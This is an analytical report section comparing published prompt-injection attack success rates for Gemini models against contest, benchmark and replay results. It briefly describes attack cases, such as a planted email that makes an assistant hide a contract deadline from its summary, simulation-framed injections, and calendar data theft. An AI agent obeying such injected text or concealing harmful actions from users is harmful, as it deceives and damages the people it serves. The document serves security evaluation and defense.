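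### Rates and exploits

The meaning of an attack success rate depends on what the tester counted. In Google's white paper, the rate is the share of 500 invented conversations in which the best trigger worked on the model, with at most one or two defenses in place. When researchers made Gemini open the windows of an apartment, they proved that one attack could get through the whole product, past every protection then in place, but they didn't show how often the trigger worked. People who publish exploits seldom list their failed attempts.

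A working exploit can exist alongside a low attack success rate. It would contradict a rate of zero for the same attack on the same product, but Google has published no such rate. Exploits do undermine the inference that users are safe because the model usually resists attacks, since an attacker needs only one route that works.

### What 6.2% would mean for an attacker

TAP succeeded in 6.2% of calendar conversations when Shi and colleagues added the Warning defense to Gemini 2.5. Suppose an attacker sends that trigger to 10,000 people, all of whom ask Gemini about the event in conversations like those in the test. The expected number of thefts is

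10,000 × 0.062 = 620.

The estimate comes from only 500 test conversations, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4.4% to 8.7%, which would mean 440 to 870 thefts.

The attacker could also try the same person several times. If each of ten tries had an independent 6.2% chance, the probability of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − 0.062)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.47.

The expected total of 620 thefts holds even if the cases aren't independent, because averages add up either way, but the actual total could be far from 620. If Gmail detected the text after the first hundred copies and blocked the rest, the attacker would get about six thefts.

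The 47% figure assumes that the tries are independent. If a trigger fails because of something lasting in a person's conversation, it will fail on later tries too. In the extreme case, the trigger would always work on 6.2% of people and never on anyone else, so ten tries would be no more likely to succeed than one. The 47% can also be too low, because an attacker who practices on their own Gemini account can learn from each failure and send a better version.

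Results from another model suggest how much repeated attempts help an attacker. The Decoder reported that a single strong attack beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases on a Gray Swan benchmark, rising to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. The ten-attempt rate is close to the 38% expected if attempts were independent, but the 100-attempt rate is well below the expected 99%. If Gemini followed the same pattern, an attack that succeeds 6.2% of the time on one attempt would succeed around 40% of the time within ten.

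### Gray Swan's public competitions

Gray Swan runs contests in which people win money for getting AI agents to misbehave. Gray Swan (2025) reports on one it held from 8 March to 6 April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Participants competed for $171,800 in prizes and made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, of which about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded.

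That overall rate mixes direct and indirect attacks. In one example from *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the contest, the user is the attacker and persuades an agent to disclose another patient's medical records. The Gemini figures in The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* are for a single attack text that worked on many models. It succeeded 58% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. In Google's email test, its best triggers succeeded against all three models more than 95% of the time, as expected, since a program had optimized them against each model.

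*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later contest limited to indirect injection, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The organizers wrote 41 scenarios, of which 18 involved ordinary tools such as email, 15 involved coding, and 8 had the agent operate a computer through screenshots. In each, the participant controlled one piece of text that the agent would read.

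An attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its answer to the user gave no sign of it. Software usually checked the action, and a language model judged the answer. In one scenario, a planted email gets the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees a normal list of urgent mail and misses the deadline.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate of the 13 models, at 8.5% of about 19,600 attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.5%. Participants successfully attacked Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted toward the results, and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

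The contest's 8.5% success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro isn't directly comparable to the 63.8% Google reports for its best attack on the same model. Google reports only its best trigger, while the contest averages over every attempt, including first drafts and bad ideas. The contest also required concealment. According to Dziemian and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, and its answer also met the contest's criteria in about 53% of those cases (0.16 × 0.53 ≈ 0.085). Google's tests don't require concealment, so 16% is the fairer number to compare with Google's results.

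In other ways the contest favored the attackers. They could read the conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A stranger sending an email would know neither, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Google's triggers, by contrast, had to work on conversations the attacking program had never seen.

### Who paid, and could that have biased the result?

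The UK institute and several AI developers sponsored the contest, which had $40,000 in prizes. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the partners and lists staff from all three as authors, but nobody from Google. Google's competitors therefore helped pay for and design a test on which Google's model did worst.

The design limits what they could have gained from that. Participants saw the models under random names, so they couldn't single out Gemini, and most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers. The testers also turned reasoning off for most models but left it on for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a separate comparison, Kimi K2 resisted attacks slightly better with reasoning on, so this difference probably didn't hurt Gemini. However, a developer that works closely with Gray Swan may have trained its models on similar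 attacks beforehand. Its low rate would then be accurate for attacks of this kind but less informative about others.

Gray Swan has since repeated the contest several times. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026 and names Google DeepMind as a partner, so Google may have joined after the round that produced the 8.5%.

### Did Gemini 3 improve?

The same researchers provide the clearest outside evidence that it did. They replayed 2,679 attacks that had succeeded against at least one of the 13 models, testing them on all 13 and two new models, including Gemini 3 Pro. The attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% of the time and on Gemini 3 Pro 16%.

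The comparison is slightly biased against the older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, because some of the attacks came from people attacking it. The researchers took at most nine attacks per model for each of the 41 scenarios, so at most 369 came from attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all of those worked again, about 36% of the rest would still have worked on it. The improvement on these attacks is therefore real and consistent with Google's claim of increased resistance.

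However, nobody in this experiment tried to write new attacks for Gemini 3 Pro. It is a non-adaptive test, like the one in which old triggers made Gemini 2.5 look far safer than it was.

### Gemini in Anthropic's comparisons

Anthropic, a competitor of Google, has published results for other companies' models alongside its own. The Decoder reported 92% as the highest rate among models including Gemini 3 Pro. That figure comes from the same benchmark as the Opus 4.5 figures above. It is presumably the rate after 100 attempts, and it may be for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 instead of Gemini. Anthropic's system card lists the benchmark under tool use, separately from its tests with adaptive attackers.

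Anthropic later replaced this benchmark because its own models had come close to a perfect score. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, the new one has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan, the UK institute and its US counterpart, CAISI. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results from July. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. For the best model from any other company, Meta's Muse Spark, the rate within 15 attempts was 16.5%. The quoted passage gives no rate for Gemini, but if Anthropic included a Gemini model, its rate within 15 attempts was at least 16.5%.

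These results help interpret the 0.7% that Google reported for Gemini 4 Argon on a Gray Swan benchmark of indirect injection. If Google used the same benchmark, Argon's ranking depends on how many attempts the figure covers. For single attempts, Argon would be slightly behind Claude Opus 4.8 (0.5%) and well ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol (3.1%). For 15 attempts, it would be ahead of every model in the July comparison.

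Anthropic chose which comparisons to publish, and its own models came first in both. Gray Swan and the two government institutes helped build the newer benchmark, which makes the result more credible. But a fixed set of attacks can't show how a model would do against an attacker who adapts to it.

### Other researchers' tests

Nasr and colleagues' search program broke an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro agent in every scenario, but this is only partly outside evidence because some of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind. Human attackers in their competition outdid the program even though their attempts counted only if the agent completed the user's task as well as the attacker's, while the program had to achieve only the attacker's.

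Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* (2026), a leaderboard on a site that collects benchmark results, gave a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, an attack success rate of 29.6% in May 2026. That was the highest rate of the five models listed, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest, at 10.7%. A leaderboard is weaker evidence than a paper that describes its methods.

Wizwand's results for Gemini 3.1 Pro differ sharply by channel. It lists an attack success rate of 12% in 50 email cases, which is six successes, and a different set of 50 could easily have produced three or ten. In 15 group chat cases, it lists 100% for all five models, including Claude. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on email attacks and found much less improvement on calendar attacks, and training that helps less on other channels could also explain the gap between email and group chat. But the other models failed every group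 chat case too, so those cases were probably easy to attack whatever the model's training.

The table shows what each outside figure for Gemini counts.

| Test | Gemini model | Attempts | Gemini's rate | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 contest, one shared attack | 2.0 Flash | One text, reused | 50% | Gray Swan, UK AI Security Institute |
| Indirect injection contest | 2.5 Pro | About 19,600 | 8.5% of attempts, 37 of 37 scenarios | Gray Swan, with UK institute and AI developers as sponsors |
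| Replay of successful attacks | 2.5 Pro | 2,679 attacks | 45% | Same as above |
| Replay of successful attacks | 3 Pro | 2,679 attacks | 16% | Same as above |
| Search program on AgentDojo | 2.5 Pro | Up to 800 per scenario | 100% of scenarios | Nasr and colleagues, some at Google DeepMind |
| Older Gray Swan benchmark | 3 Pro | 1, 10 and 100 | 92% at most | Gray Swan benchmark, published by Anthropic |
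| LivePI | 3.1 Pro | Not listed | 29.6% | Listed by Wizwand |

The rates in this table can't show a trend across versions because, apart from the replays, no two tests used the same attacks and rules.

### Where outsiders agree with Google

Google and outside researchers both find that more attempts lead to more successful attacks. In the indirect injection contest, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that people were running out of ideas. One family of attacks, which presents the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked with minor changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

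They also agree that a more capable model isn't automatically a safer one. Shi and colleagues concluded this from successive versions of Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on a test of difficult science questions and found only a weak correlation (−0.31), which could easily be chance with 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi.

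Outside results give less support to Google's suggestion that more capable models are harder to protect. Among Anthropic's models, the most capable was the most resistant, with attack success rates of 0.5% for Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5. How a developer trains its models seems to matter more than how capable they are.

The outside evidence also supports adding layers, at least against known attacks. Reflection AI wrote a short policy telling agents to treat tool output as data, much as Google's reminders do in Workspace, and tested it on 11 models with a fixed attack. The attack success rate against OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B fell from 32.5% to 5.2% on one benchmark and from 38.6% to 11.6% on another. Most models completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. VentureBeat reports a similar result for Meta, whose two added filters cut attack success on AgentDojo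 from 17.6% to 1.75%. Neither test included Gemini, and Reflection AI warns that its results don't apply to attackers who adapt. Nasr and colleagues beat similar filters by adapting their attacks.

### What the outside tests add

Google's published rates mostly cover text attacks that try to make Gemini send out private data through one extra function call. Outside tests show that these rates leave out some of the worst cases.

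The largest gap is in computer use. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time in the contest's screenshot scenarios, almost twice the 8.9% with ordinary tools. Across all models, attacks succeeded less often with screenshots than with tools (3.1% against 4.8%), so this weakness was particular to Gemini or at least much worse there. Google published no injection rate for the Computer Use model it built from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the 16.2% is the closest available figure.

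Many contest attacks also didn't steal information. An agent can do serious harm by hiding a deadline or adding a security hole to someone's code, and the Warning defense doesn't address this because it only forbids disclosure. The organizers chose harmful actions related to the user's task. An assistant that sorts email has good reason to mark messages as read, so comparing the agent's actions with the user's request would be less effective at detecting these attacks than at detecting the calendar theft in Google's tests.

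Outsiders have also tested longer chains of actions. AgentDojo tests agents on tasks that take a series of steps, and the exploits against Gemini's products often needed several tools or several turns of conversation. Shi and colleagues describe their published results as representative of a wider, private set of tests. Outsiders can't check that, and the contest results for computer use give some reason to doubt that email and calendar tests represent everything an agent does.

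### Google's best reply

Google can answer that nearly all of these rates, including its own, come from testing models outside its products. The contest, the academic tests and the white paper's tests all used models in simulated environments, without Gmail's filters, Chrome's site limits or Workspace's confirmation steps.

The search for a trigger would also be harder in practice. Google assumed that no rate limit or monitoring would interrupt its programs, which sent thousands of queries (2,160 for TAP's best trigger against Gemini 2.5 in each scenario). Someone who sent thousands of near-identical injections through a Gemini account might attract attention before finding one that worked. An attacker could use the developer interface instead, but a trigger that works there may fail in a product with different instructions.

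This argument is a good reply to anyone who reads 94.6% or 100% as a Gmail user's risk. It is much weaker against the exploits, which succeeded in real products with their defense layers on. It also assumes that the layers work well together, and Google has not published any measurement of that.

Anthropic's browser tests show how such a measurement could be done. One test compared attack success rates with and without safeguards. According to VentureBeat, professional attackers made ten attempts in each of 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of training. An earlier test compared the browser extension Anthropic was about to release with its original version, and an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts per environment. Anthropic ran both tests itself, so they aren't independent, but they measure the effect of the layers directly.

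The equivalent for Google would be to run an adaptive attack on Gemini's products twice, once with every defense layer on and once with only the model, and report the attack's success rate after one, ten and 100 attempts.

Showing near-immunity would take many attempts. If the true attack success rate were 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 independent attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing even one success, so finding none in a few hundred would be weak evidence of near-immunity. Rewording one trigger 3,000 times wouldn't count as 3,000 independent attempts.

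An outside organization could run the test. In November 2026, Reflection AI described a three-week Gray Swan contest, sponsored by several AI developers, in which people compete for large prizes by attacking agents in the software that companies ship. If Gemini's products are among the targets, the contest could supply the figure that Google's reply depends on.
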